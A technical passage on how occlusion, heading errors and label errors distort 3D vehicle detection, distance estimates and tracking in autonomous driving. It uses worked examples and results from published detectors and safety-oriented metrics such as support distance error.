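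The check can also fail because of the second cause on Xu and colleagues' list. If the obstacle's surface returns no pulses, the check finds no nearer point and treats the cut edge as the object's real edge.

### How a camera misplaces a half-hidden car

On a flat road, a camera can get the distance to a car from the place where the tyres touch the ground. The lower that point appears in the image, the closer the car is:

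*Z* = *f* *Y* / *d*,

where *Z* is the distance, *f* the focal length in pixels, *Y* the height of the camera above the road and *d* the number of pixels between the horizon and the contact point. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres high, a contact point 75 pixels below the horizon gives 1,000 × 1.5 / 75 = 20 metres.

Now a low wall hides the lowest 15 pixels of the car. If the software treats the lowest visible point as the ground contact, *d* is 60 and the estimated distance becomes 25 metres. The 5-metre error is longer than the car, and it is dangerous because the car is closer than the estimate.

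Ulurak and Kıraç (2026), in *MonoMIP*, give a general formula for what happens when software treats a point at height *h* as if it lay on the road:

Δ*Z* = *Z* *h* / (*Y* − *h*).

At 20 metres, 15 pixels correspond to 0.3 metres of bodywork, so the error is 20 × 0.3 / 1.2 = 5 metres, as before. If a wall hid the same 0.3 metres of a car 40 metres away, the error would be 10 metres. The error rises steeply with the height of the obstacle, and hiding the lowest 0.75 metres of the car would double the estimated distance.

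The car's height in the image also gives an estimate of its distance. The distance equals the focal length times the car's real height, divided by its height in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall covers 75 pixels at 20 metres. But if the software counts only the 60 visible pixels, it calculates 1,000 × 1.5 / 60, which is 25 metres again. The two results match exactly only because the car's height equals the camera's height above the road. To get 20 metres, the network must correctly estimate the car's full height in pixels, including the part behind the wall.

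It also needs the car's real height, which a single image doesn't give. Beker, Kato and colleagues (2020), in *Monocular Differentiable Rendering for Self-Supervised 3D Object Detection*, therefore penalise boxes that stray far from average car dimensions. They also note a weakness in the method of Mousavian and colleagues, which fits a 3D box so that it projects tightly into the 2D box around the car. When occlusion or truncation cuts the 2D box short, the method fits the 3D box to the wrong outline.

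Occlusion can also make a distance estimate too short. A depth map assigns a distance to every pixel, and some of the pixels inside a half-hidden object's 2D box belong to the obstacle in front of it. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) compared two distance estimates for pedestrians in KITTI images, one from the height of the 2D box and one from the nearest surface in the depth map. For a fully visible pedestrian, the box height gave 10.5 metres and the depth map 10.7. For a half-hidden one, the box height gave 20.8 metres and the depth map gave 13.6, which was the distance to the obstacle.

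They use this disagreement to detect occlusion without extra training. Their score correctly ranks a heavily occluded pedestrian against a fully visible one about 91 percent of the time. They didn't test it on vehicles. Cars add a complication because a car's nearest surface may be several metres from the centre of its box even when nothing blocks the view.

### Which depth cues networks use

A network trained to estimate depth isn't given a formula, so researchers have to find out by experiment which cues it uses. *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) tested four networks on KITTI images with cars pasted in, varying the cars' size, vertical position or both. When a car shrank as if it were moving away but its ground contact stayed in place, none of the networks changed its distance estimate. When only the vertical position changed, all four could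 still roughly estimate the distance. The calculation with the wall is therefore a fair model of how these networks could go wrong.

Van Dijk and de Croon then erased parts of a car to see which ones MonoDepth, one of the four, needed to detect it. Erasing the middle of the car made little difference. When they erased the bottom edge, only the sides remained in the depth map, as two thin objects. The dark shadow under the car seems to matter most. MonoDepth failed to detect a fridge standing on the road until they painted a shadow beneath it. An obstacle that hides a car's tyres and shadow might therefore remove much of the car from the depth map, rather than just shift the estimate by 5 metres. Erasing pixels isn't quite the same as putting a wall in front of the car, though, because a wall has its own outline and ground contact.

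Using the vertical position also makes a network sensitive to camera tilt. If the ego vehicle brakes and its nose dips by 1 degree, everything in the example image moves by about 17 pixels. In ordinary KITTI images, MonoDepth's depth maps reflected only about 60 percent of such shifts in the horizon. The remaining 7 pixels would change the estimated distance of a car at 20 metres to about 18 or 22 metres, even if the car were fully visible.

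In *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, Mortimer and Wünsche (2023) repeated the MonoDepth experiments with DPT, a newer transformer network. DPT relied less on ground contact and also used the size of familiar objects. It coped better with camera tilt and detected the fridge without a painted shadow. Its training data was also larger and more varied than MonoDepth's, so the improvement may have little to do with the transformer design.

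*GVDepth* (2024), a depth network for ground vehicles, deliberately uses both cues. It estimates distance from object size and from ground contact, then combines the two estimates probabilistically. The size estimate is less reliable when objects in a new environment have unfamiliar dimensions, and the ground-contact estimate needs a camera at a fixed position above the road. Combining them helps when only one is wrong. But a wall hiding the bottom of a car can bias both in the same direction. If both then gave 25 metres, their agreement would wrongly suggest that the distance was correct.

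### Scores for partly and largely hidden cars

KITTI's labels divide cars into fully visible, partly occluded and largely occluded. Ulurak and Kıraç broke down the results of three recent detectors that each use a single camera image. The figures are average precision for cars, in percent.

| Detector | Fully visible | Partly occluded | Largely occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoMIP | 18.23 | 7.40 | 1.49 |
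| MonoCoP | 16.88 | 6.29 | 0.86 |
| MonoDGP | 17.14 | 5.76 | 0.65 |

MonoMIP, the paper's own detector, projects image features onto four horizontal planes between the road and roughly roof height, so it doesn't have to treat every pixel as part of the road. It had the highest score at each occlusion level, but its average precision was still more than 90% lower for largely occluded cars than for fully visible ones. Its lead is less certain than this drop, because the headline result comes from the best of ten training runs, whose overall scores ranged from 24.80 to 25.84.

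The detectors may have found more of the hidden cars than a score near 1 percent suggests, because KITTI only counts a detection if its box has an intersection over union of at least 0.7 with the true box. An otherwise perfect box for a 4.5-metre car falls below that if it is 0.8 metres off along the car's length, and an error of 5 metres is far outside the limit. Distance may also account for part of the drop. Among the KITTI pedestrians that Onyenweaku and colleagues studied, the occluded ones were 16.9 metres away on average and the visible ones 13.2. If hidden cars are also further away, detectors would score worse on them even without occlusion.

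In an early study, *Towards Scene Understanding with Detailed 3D Object Representations*, Zia, Stark and Schindler (2014) fitted a flexible wireframe of a car to KITTI images. Their software compared the image with 288 masks representing common ways a car can be hidden, such as behind a post or past the edge of the picture, and ignored the parts that the chosen mask covered. Even when cars were heavily occluded, it placed more than 43 percent of those it detected within 1 metre of their true position and more than 55 percent within 1.5 metres. Nearly half of the detected cars could therefore still be more than 1.5 metres out of place, and the figures exclude cars the software failed to detect.

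### Heading as more of the object disappears

In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (June 2026), Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues trained a network to estimate an object's orientation from a single image. To measure how its estimates get worse as an obstacle grows, they placed one black rectangle over each test object and enlarged it in steps, from nothing to 80 percent of the 2D box around the object.

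| Share of the 2D box covered | Orientations within 30° of the truth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79.8% |
| 40% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 20.4% |

Covering the first 40 percent of the object lowered accuracy by only 5 percentage points, but going from 50 to 80 percent lowered it by another 50. A random heading for an upright object without symmetry would be within 30 degrees of the true heading one time in six, so the result at 80 percent coverage is not much better than guessing.

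The curve covers 12 types of object, including aeroplanes, bottles and chairs, so it does not describe cars specifically. Cars alone scored 96.7 percent with nothing hidden. The measure covers tilt as well as heading, and it counts an error of 40 degrees the same as a heading flip.

The type of occluder also matters. On a dataset with more realistic occluders, Fischer and colleagues' network still got 63.0 percent right with 60 to 80 percent of the object hidden. Orient Anything V2, the network that outputs a probability for each direction, got 70.6 percent, although it used larger images and its training data overlapped with the test data. The sharp drop past the halfway point may be partly due to the training, in which the researchers covered parts of the images with random patches, each 5 to 30 percent of the picture.

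Which part of a car is hidden probably matters as much as how much of it is hidden. In Mousavian and colleagues' grey-patch test, orientation estimates depended most on tyres, lights and mirrors. A hedge that hides a car's front and rear lights could therefore remove much of the evidence for which way the car faces, even if most of the bodywork stays visible.

### Completing the missing shape

One remedy is to estimate the hidden shape before or while fitting the box. To measure how much this could help, Xu and colleagues filled in the missing points of KITTI cars with points from similar cars, then trained and tested an existing LiDAR detector on the completed data. When they filled in all the missing points, including those on the far sides, the differences between occlusion levels vanished and average precision rose above 99 percent. But the experiment used the labelled boxes to place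 the points, even in the test scenes, so the completed points outlined the boxes the detector had to find. The 99 percent figure is therefore an upper bound that we shouldn't expect a real system to reach.

Their detector, BtcDet, does not have the labels when it runs. It first marks the regions the laser could not measure, which are the spaces behind each LiDAR point and the gaps where no pulse returned. A network then estimates the probability that each small cell in those regions contains part of an object. The detector uses these probabilities both to propose boxes and to refine them. It can therefore extend a car's box into a region hidden by a van, but the probabilities provide no basis for extending it into space the laser has shown to be empty.

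The software fills in the training targets for hidden cells using two assumptions. The first is that cars are roughly symmetrical, so it mirrors the visible points across the centre line of the labelled box. The second is that cars resemble each other, so it takes the remaining points from the three best-matching cars in the training data. Mirroring alone can't restore a front end hidden on both sides, and it needs an accurate centre line. If the line is 20 centimetres off, the mirrored side is 40 centimetres off.

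BtcDet, published by Xu and colleagues in 2021, outperformed all earlier published detectors at locating cars and cyclists on KITTI. That result is weak evidence of how well it locates unusual vehicles, because the training data may contain no good match for them.

More recent work has mostly made completion faster or applied it to other designs. *TransBridge* (2025) reports that filling in points makes a detector much slower, so it trains a network to do completion and detection together. The detector produces its boxes before the completion step, so it can skip that step on the road. *Shape-Prior-Based Point Cloud Completion for Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies completion to detectors that save time by computing only where there is data, and reports a benefit mainly for heavily occluded objects.

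Completion also needs enough points to work from. *Generating Roadside LiDAR Datasets from Vehicle-Side Datasets via Novel View Synthesis* (2026) describes software that creates training data. The software labels vehicles with too few points "unreconstructable" and leaves them out. It also removes stray road points, because the completion network might otherwise build them into the vehicle. Leaving vehicles out is acceptable when preparing a dataset, but a car in traffic still has to account for vehicles it can barely detect.

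### Learning from amodal labels

Training on amodal boxes already teaches a network to include hidden parts, without a separate completion step. In the pedestrian study, Onyenweaku and colleagues trained a detector on KITTI's 2D boxes, which span a person's full height even when something hides the legs. They then estimated the pedestrians' heights from its output. The median was 1.83 metres for fully visible people and 1.81 metres for largely occluded ones, so the typical box hardly shrank.

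Some boxes are much worse than the typical one. Among largely occluded pedestrians, 15 percent of the boxes were more than 10 percent too short, compared with 1 percent among visible pedestrians. The detector also missed 27 percent of the largely occluded pedestrians and 3 percent of the visible ones. Occluded vehicles are likely to be harder to size, because the length of a van varies far more than the height of an adult.

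Amodal labels can also be wrong. If the recording never shows the front of a parked van, the person drawing the box has to estimate where it is. Training then rewards the network for reproducing that estimate, and the benchmark scores the network against it. A large dataset can make up for some of these gaps, since different parts are hidden on different vehicles. *Towards Learning to Complete Anything in Lidar* (2025) trained a network on many incomplete shapes and found that it learned to produce full shapes and amodal boxes from a single sweep.

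### Combining views over time

As the ego vehicle drives past the van, more of the parked car comes into view. A system that stores earlier sweeps can combine them and keep its estimate of the car's length even if something hides the front again. Rieken and Maurer's tracker does this using the labels from the ray-tracing check. If it has already measured a car as 4.5 metres long and a new sweep shows only 1.5 metres with an open end, it does not use the shorter length to determine whether the two boxes belong to the same car.

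A changing view can also make a stationary object appear to move. Suppose the visible part of the parked car grows from 1.5 to 4.5 metres in one second, and the software fits a box to the visible part each time. The centre of the box moves forward by 1.5 metres, so a tracker that follows the centre calculates a speed of 1.5 metres per second, as if the car were pulling out. Rieken and Maurer avoid this by tracking the best-observed point instead, in this case the rear corner, which stays in place as the rest of the car comes into view.

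Gathering more views takes time. Their tracker passes on a new moving object only after at least three updates and 2 metres of movement, and a car emerging from a side street at 5 metres per second takes 0.4 seconds to move that far. Combining views is also harder for moving vehicles than for parked ones. A car at 10 metres per second travels 1 metre between sweeps a tenth of a second apart, so the software must shift the older points by the car's estimated motion before combining them. If that estimate is wrong by 1 metre per second, points from half a second ago end up half a metre out of place.

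In some situations, combining sweeps adds nothing useful. A car that has just appeared from behind a truck has no earlier observations to draw on. If a car drives alongside a truck at the same speed, the truck may hide the same part of it for as long as the ego vehicle follows them, so each new sweep repeats the same partial view.

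## How an error in the box becomes an error in distance

For the planner, software calculates the distance to another vehicle's nearest surface from the centre, size and heading of that vehicle's 3D bounding box. An error in any of these can make the vehicle seem closer or further away than it is.

### From the centre to the surface

Seen from above, each corner of a box of length *L* and width *W* lies *L*/2 in front of or behind the centre and *W*/2 to one side. Let *ψ* be the relative heading, the angle between the other vehicle's heading and the ego vehicle's. Moving *L*/2 along the other vehicle covers (*L*/2) cos *ψ* in the ego vehicle's forward direction, and moving *W*/2 across it covers (*W*/2) sin *ψ*. For the corner that sticks out furthest, both movements count in the same direction. The box therefore extends from its centre by

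(*L*/2)|cos *ψ*| + (*W*/2)|sin *ψ*|

along the ego vehicle's axis, and by

(*L*/2)|sin *ψ*| + (*W*/2)|cos *ψ*|

across it. Subtracting these half-extents from the distances to the centre gives the two support distances. For the parked car from the earlier example, the sideways distance is 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 metres, as before.

### Heading errors with the centre held fixed

Suppose a car 4.8 metres long and 1.9 metres wide has stopped with its centre 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, facing the same way. Half its length is 2.4 metres, so its rear is 17.6 metres away. If a detector gets the centre and size right but places the box crosswise, the box extends only half the car's width, 0.95 metres, towards the ego vehicle. The nearest surface then appears to be 19.05 metres away, 1.45 metres too far.

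If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² to stop exactly at the estimated surface, it reaches the real one with 1.45 metres of braking still to go, travelling at √(2 × 6 × 1.45), or about 4.2 metres per second (15 km/h). The impact speed is the same for any higher approach speed. This calculation assumes that the error persists. If the vehicle was travelling at 10 metres per second and the software corrected the distance just as braking began, braking at 7.3 m/s² would still prevent the collision. A planner that normally stops a few metres short would also avoid it.

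The same crosswise box extends 1.45 metres too far on each side, so the car may also seem to block the neighbouring lane. One heading error can therefore cause the perception system to miss a real danger ahead and report a false one to the side.

Smaller heading errors have little effect on the distance ahead. For this car, they make the rear seem up to 18 centimetres too close, and it seems too far away only when the error exceeds 43 degrees. Heading errors affect sideways distances much more. If the car is in the next lane and has turned 10 degrees towards the ego vehicle's lane, its sideways half-extent is 2.4 × 0.174 + 0.95 × 0.985 = 1.35 metres. A detector that misses the turn reports 0.95 metres, so it underestimates how far the car extends towards the ego vehicle's lane by 0.40 metres. For a truck 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, the same mistake causes an underestimate of 1.02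 metres, almost all of the 1.1 metres of clearance in the parked-car example.

A heading error of exactly 180 degrees doesn't change either distance, because the reversed box covers the same space. Many large heading errors may be of this kind. In *Contour Errors*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2025) compared a LiDAR-based tracker's output with nuScenes labels. Of 4,414 cars within 30 metres, 1,474 had heading errors above 30 degrees, but 1,424 of those passed the test for intersection over union (IoU). A car-sized box turned by 45 degrees about its centre has an IoU of about 0.41, below the usual thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Most of the large errors were therefore probably near-complete reversals, which can cause errors in motion prediction but barely affect the current distance.

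### Fixing the near side instead of the centre

These calculations assume that the detector places the centre of the box correctly. However, sensors measure the near side of a vehicle, and the network has to infer the centre. If it places the stopped car's rear correctly at 17.6 metres but predicts that the car is crosswise, it puts the centre at 18.55 metres instead of 20, but the nearest surface is still at the right distance. The effect of an error in length also depends on which point is correct. If a detector predicts a length of 10 metres for a 12-metre truck and places the centre correctly, the rear appears 1 metre too far away. If it places the rear correctly, the box is 2 metres short at the front, which doesn't affect a car following behind.

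Detectors seem to locate the near side of an object better than its centre. *Inferring Spatial Uncertainty in Object Detection* (2020) describes a test that replaced the estimated sizes of boxes with the true ones while keeping either the estimated centre or the estimated nearest corner fixed. Average precision improved much more with the corner fixed, for every network and dataset tested. People who label LiDAR data also have trouble locating the centre. According to *Rethinking the Encoding and Annotating of 3D Bounding Box* (2025), it often lies in empty space with few or no laser returns, so annotators have to work it out from the visible edges.

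Guessing the centre from typical sizes works especially badly when vehicles differ from those in the detector's training data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen*, therefore added a second stage, EdgeHead, that corrects only the box's nearest corner and heading, not its size. During training, the software turns the box to its true heading before measuring the corner's error, because the heading correction would otherwise move the corner out of place again.

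*CornerPoint3D* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a detector that looks for the nearest corner from the start. A corner identifies a box less clearly than a centre does, because up to four boxes of the same size and alignment can share it, and two may still fit even if the corner must be the one nearest to the sensor. The network therefore also estimates the direction and distance from the corner to the centre. Both designs located near surfaces better than standard detectors when the researchers trained them on one public dataset and tested them on another.

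Placing one corner correctly isn't always enough to get the sideways distance right, though, because the detector has to locate the whole near side, including its angle. Suppose the 12-metre truck is ahead in the lane to the right and has turned 10 degrees towards the ego vehicle's lane. Its rear left corner is closest to the sensors, but its front left corner reaches furthest towards the ego vehicle's path. If the detector places the rear corner correctly but misses the turn, it underestimates that reach by 12 × sin 10° = 2.08 metres, twice the error it would make if it placed the centre correctly and missed the same turn.

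### Support distance error

Intersection over union (IoU) gives equal weight to errors at the near and far ends of a vehicle. If one box for the 4.8-metre car is 0.8 metres too short at the front and another is 0.8 metres too short at the rear, both have an IoU of 0.83. For an ego vehicle behind the car, only the box that is short at the rear gives the wrong distance.

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, proposed a measure of this difference, called support distance error (SDE). The researchers, from Waymo and Google, draw two lines through the centre of the ego vehicle, one along its heading and one at right angles to it. The lateral support distance is the shortest distance from the other vehicle's boundary to the line along the heading. The longitudinal support distance is the shortest distance to the line across it. If a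 line passes through the vehicle, that distance is zero. In each direction, the error is

SDE = true support distance − estimated support distance.

A positive error means that the estimated boundary extends too far towards the ego vehicle's line. This can cause needless braking, and Deng and colleagues point out that a sudden stop could lead to a collision from behind. A negative error means that part of the other vehicle lies outside the estimated boundary, so the planner may choose a path through that part. The stopped car judged to be crosswise has a longitudinal error of −1.45 metres. The missed 10-degree turns have lateral errors of −0.40 metres for the car and −1.02 metres for the truck.

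For their main results, Deng and colleagues drop the sign and take the larger of the two errors, so a box 20 centimetres too large counts the same as one 20 centimetres too small. Some later scores, including Tanaka and colleagues' planning-aware average precision, penalise the dangerous direction more heavily.

Support distance error can also apply to a later moment. The software moves the current box along the other vehicle's true path and measures its distance from the ego vehicle's later position. This excludes motion prediction errors and shows how the current box's shape error will matter as the viewpoint changes. In the earlier example, a detector judged a 7-metre delivery van to be 6 metres long but placed the rear of the box correctly at the bumper. The longitudinal error is zero while the ego vehicle approaches from behind. Once the ego vehicle has passed, the van's front is the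 nearest end and the error is −1 metre, which could matter if the ego vehicle pulls back in too early.

### Support distance and collision calls

To test whether the measure reflects risk, Deng and colleagues ran PV-RCNN, then one of the best LiDAR detectors, on the validation set of the Waymo Open Dataset. They approximated each object's true shape by combining its LiDAR points from every moment the sensors saw it. They counted any overlap between an object and a box 80 percent larger than the ego vehicle as a collision. If the enlargement applies to the width, a car 2 metres wide becomes 3.6 metres wide, so passing another vehicle with half a metre to spare counts as a collision.

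The researchers collected every collision that appeared with either the true shape or the detector's box, then compared those that appeared with both to those that appeared with only one.

| Measure | Correct collision calls: mean | Correct: median | Wrong calls: mean | Wrong: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.904 | 0.903 |
| Support distance error | 0.114 m | 0.094 m | 0.162 m | 0.153 m |

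Mean IoU was practically the same in both groups, but mean support distance error was 42 percent higher for the wrong calls. Repeating the test with a different description of the true shapes gave almost identical figures.

This is good evidence that IoU misses something relevant to collisions, but weaker evidence that support distance error predicts crashes. The collision test checks whether a boundary reaches into the space around the ego vehicle, and the error measures how far that boundary is from its true position, so the two are partly related by construction. Also, no planner reacted to the boxes, and the test treats false alarms and missed collisions alike.

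### Boxes, visible outlines and StarPoly

Even a perfectly placed box has a support distance error, because cars have rounded corners instead of square ones. Deng and colleagues tried two closer-fitting shapes. The visible contour is the tightest outline without dents around the LiDAR points in the current sweep. A small neural network called StarPoly estimates the other shape, the amodal contour, which outlines the whole vehicle, including its hidden parts.

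StarPoly starts with the LiDAR points inside a detector's box or within 30 centimetres of it. It estimates how far the vehicle extends from the box's centre in 256 fixed directions, then joins the end points to form an outline. The dataset has no true outlines to learn from, so StarPoly is trained to produce outlines that enclose the points collected from all sweeps, follow the currently visible surface closely and cover as little area as possible.

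The table gives the mean support distance errors in centimetres. The first three result columns start from PV-RCNN's boxes, and the last uses the labelled boxes.

| Distance | PV-RCNN box | Visible contour | StarPoly | Labelled box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 10.7 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.8 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 10–20 m | 14.0 | 15.5 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| 20–40 m | 20.7 | 26.6 | 15.2 | 13.2 |

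The paper gives two figures for StarPoly's distance error at 0 to 5 metres. The table lists 6.3 centimetres, 41 percent less than the error from the detector's box, but the text gives 8.6 centimetres, around 20 percent less. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. StarPoly improves on the box either way, but the size of the improvement at this closest range is uncertain.

The visible contour is more accurate than the box only within 10 metres. Further away, sparse points and occlusion make it less accurate, because it can't include what the current sweep missed. Its error also rises sharply when the researchers evaluate it at later moments, as other sides of the vehicle become the nearest ones. StarPoly keeps its advantage over the box at those later moments, though Deng and colleagues say its outlines are still imperfect on hidden sides. StarPoly also depends on the original box, so if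 the box misses a vehicle's corner by more than 30 centimetres, StarPoly never receives the points from that corner.

Most of PV-RCNN's boxes were too large, so the typical error is on the cautious side. But average errors of 10 to 20 centimetres do not rule out the much larger errors in the worked examples. If one box in a hundred is off by 1.45 metres and the rest are perfect, the mean error is only 1.5 centimetres.

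### A different ranking of detectors

A mean distance error also leaves out vehicles the detector missed and boxes it placed on empty road. Deng and colleagues therefore built support distance error into average precision. In SDE-AP, a box counts as correct if this error is below 20 centimetres, about twice the average error of the labelled boxes. SDE-APD also weights each object by 1/*d*³, where *d* is its distance from the ego vehicle, so a car 5 metres away gets 64 times the weight of one 20 metres away.

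| Detector | Average precision with IoU | SDE-APD |
|---|---|---|
| 5F-MVF++ (five sweeps) | 0.863 | 0.874 |
| MVF++ | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| PV-RCNN | 0.797 | 0.808 |
| PointPillars | 0.720 | 0.817 |

PointPillars, a simple and fast detector, is clearly last on the usual IoU-based score but overtakes PV-RCNN on SDE-APD. Within 5 metres, it also beats MVF++ on SDE-AP. Distance weighting alone does not explain the change, because PointPillars stays last when the same weights are applied to the IoU-based score. But its overall lead over PV-RCNN is only 0.009 and disappears when nearby objects are weighted less heavily. A detector can therefore be better at close range than its benchmark rank suggests, though this result does not show that PointPillars is safer.

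Replacing boxes with StarPoly outlines shrank the gap between PV-RCNN and the best detector to a third of its size. Near the ego vehicle, much of the difference between detectors therefore came from the outlines of their boxes, which a later stage could correct.

### Newer measurements

These results are for detectors from 2021 or earlier. Newer studies mostly report pass rates or weighted overlaps instead of errors in centimetres, so they don't show directly how much near-surface accuracy has improved since.

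Kaul and colleagues define contour error as the largest distance from either box's corners nearest the ego vehicle to the surface of the other box. In their nuScenes test, 47 percent of the car matches passed the contour test but failed the IoU threshold of 0.7. Fewer than 0.1 percent passed the IoU test but failed the contour test.

However, "close enough" meant within 2.5 metres. The detection of one car 25 metres ahead met this limit with contour errors of 1.60 to 2.03 metres. If the box placed that car's rear 2 metres too far away, an ego vehicle braking at 6 m/s² to stop exactly at the estimated rear would hit the car at 4.9 m/s. The measure also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a box that extends beyond the vehicle from one that leaves part of it uncovered. Kaul and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 metre for objects within 10 metres, which would be more useful for judging safety.

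*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a score, USC, that requires the estimated box to cover the whole vehicle as seen from the ego vehicle, with its nearest point and outer visible corners no further away than the true ones. USC does not penalise a box for being too large or too close. Of the nine detectors the paper tests on nuScenes, two with strong conventional scores, the camera detector PGD and the fusion detector BEVFusion, did comparatively badly on coverage. In earlier simulations by the same group, a combination of USC and the nuScenes detection score correlated more strongly with collision rates (0.93) than the detection score alone (0.81).

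Their other score, EC-IoU, measures overlap, giving more weight to the parts of a vehicle closest to the ego vehicle. For a car centred 10 metres ahead, the rear bumper at 7.6 metres has a weight of (10/7.6)² = 1.73, and the front bumper at 12.4 metres has 0.65. A box slightly too far away therefore scores worse than one slightly too close.

This matters for one proposed remedy for occlusion, adding data from roadside sensors. At an intersection in Germany, roadside LiDAR raised a LiDAR detector's average precision from 57.0 to 67.5 percent with ordinary IoU, but only from 55.1 to 55.8 percent with EC-IoU. The combined system found more vehicles but placed their near sides less accurately, because it tended to put boxes slightly too far from the ego vehicle. A detector that used both cameras and LiDAR kept more of the benefit, rising from 60.9 to 68.4 percent under EC-IoU.

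Liao and colleagues also used EC-IoU in training, adding it to the detection loss of SparseDrive, a network trained for both perception and planning. Averaged over ten training runs, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, although ordinary IoU dropped slightly. This fits the idea that near surfaces matter more than overall overlap. But the test used recorded drives, so the network's plans never affected its later input, and such low rates are based on few collisions.

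Even some measures designed for safety use the centre. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake for phantom objects and for real ones it missed. For an object moving at constant speed, the required braking is

*a* = Δ*v*² / (2(*R* − Δ*v* *t*)),

where Δ*v* is the closing speed, *t* the reaction time and *R* the distance to the object's centre. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary 12-metre truck at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and the truck's centre 20 metres ahead. The formula gives 2.9 m/s². But the truck's rear is only 14 metres away, and stopping before it takes 4.5 m/s². The longer the vehicle, the more the formula understates the danger of missing it.

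### When the reference box is wrong

All these scores depend on labels, and labels for moving vehicles can have larger errors than those the scores are meant to detect. *USC* (2022), which introduced the coverage requirement, assumes perfect labels. A rotating LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second per sweep, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres. The label should show where the car was at one instant, but annotators often fit the box to points the sensor recorded slightly earlier or later.

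*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correct box positions by requiring each vehicle to follow a physically possible path that fits the timing of its LiDAR points. In ten recordings from each of three datasets, labels were misplaced by up to 2.5 metres. In the Argoverse 2 recordings, chosen for their fast traffic, the errors had a standard deviation of about 45 centimetres along the direction of travel and 18 centimetres across it. Nearby vehicles were affected as much as distant ones.

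When a car is driving ahead in the same lane, its direction of travel is also the direction in which the ego vehicle has to stop, so the label error becomes an error in longitudinal distance. A typical error of 45 centimetres is more than twice the 20-centimetre limit in SDE-AP. The Waymo Open Dataset was not among the three datasets, so the size of the effect on Deng and colleagues' results is unknown. However, they use labelled boxes to work out how vehicles move between moments, so their scores for later moments are exposed to the same problem. The timing of the laser points makes no difference for parked and stopped vehicles, so near-surface errors measured on them are more trustworthy.

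## How wrong positions and headings mislead motion prediction

An error in a box can grow once software uses the box to predict motion. In the earlier example, a detector that missed a car's 10-degree turn got the car's sideways reach wrong by 0.40 metres. If that car is moving at 5 metres per second, the same heading error puts its predicted position 2.6 metres off to the side after three seconds.

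### Linking boxes into tracks

Motion prediction needs a vehicle's history, which the tracker builds by linking boxes from successive sweeps. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, describe a deliberately simple tracker that follows the usual steps. For each new sweep, it predicts where every known box should be, assuming the vehicle's velocity has not changed. It then compares the predicted boxes with the detected ones, by overlap or by the distance between centres, and uses a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm to find the best overall pairing.

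A Kalman filter then combines each predicted box with its detected partner, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. For a single number, such as a car's position along the road, the rule is

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), where *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*).

*P* is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and *R* is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that a car is 30 metres along the road, with a typical error of 0.3 metres, and the detector places it at 30.5 metres, with a typical error of 0.4 metres. *K* is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36, and the new estimate is 30.18 metres. The filter adjusts the velocity in a similar way, so a run of detections ahead of the predictions raises the estimated speed.

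Position errors can prevent a tracker from linking a vehicle's boxes from one frame to the next. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2024) report in *MCTrack* that distances estimated from cameras can be wrong by as much as 10 metres, so a car's new box may be far from its predicted one. Their tracker tries to match the unmatched boxes again by projecting them onto the camera image, where an error in distance matters much less.

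A sharp turn can also make a tracker lose a car. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) compares trackers on nuScenes recordings. In one comparison, the tracker of Weng and colleagues loses a turning car because the predicted box no longer overlaps any detected box. A matching rule that allows for uncertainty kept track of the car, but the estimated heading was still visibly wrong until the filter also included the rate of turn. Weng and colleagues had found that including the rate of turn made no clear difference on KITTI. The datasets may differ because of the time between boxes. A car turning at 30 degrees per second rotates only 3 degrees between KITTI's sweeps, but 15 degrees between nuScenes' labelled moments, which are half a second apart.

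### When the heading suddenly reverses

A Kalman filter handles a heading flip badly. If a track's heading is 0 degrees, a new detection's heading is 178 degrees, and the filter weights them equally, the updated heading is 89 degrees, which turns the box across the lane. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the turned box has an intersection over union of 0.25 with the true box.

Weng and colleagues therefore added a correction. A car cannot turn around in a tenth of a second, so if the two headings differ by more than 90 degrees, the software rotates the track's heading by 180 degrees before combining them. In the example, the track's heading becomes 180 degrees and the combined heading becomes 179 degrees. On KITTI, removing this correction increased the number of track interruptions from 15 to 50.

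The correction keeps the box lined up with the vehicle, but it always adjusts the track to fit the latest detection. A single reversed heading therefore reverses the track, even after ten correct ones. This problem could not show up in the researchers' scores, because they matched boxes by overlap, which a reversal does not change. A tracker could instead turn the new detection to fit the track. That would keep one bad sweep from reversing a correct track, but it would also preserve a heading that was wrong from the start.

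Voting over several sweeps works if the heading flips are independent. If the detector reverses the heading at random in one sweep out of ten, the majority vote of five sweeps is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But when both vehicles are standing still, the detector receives nearly the same points in every sweep, so it will probably make the same mistake each time.

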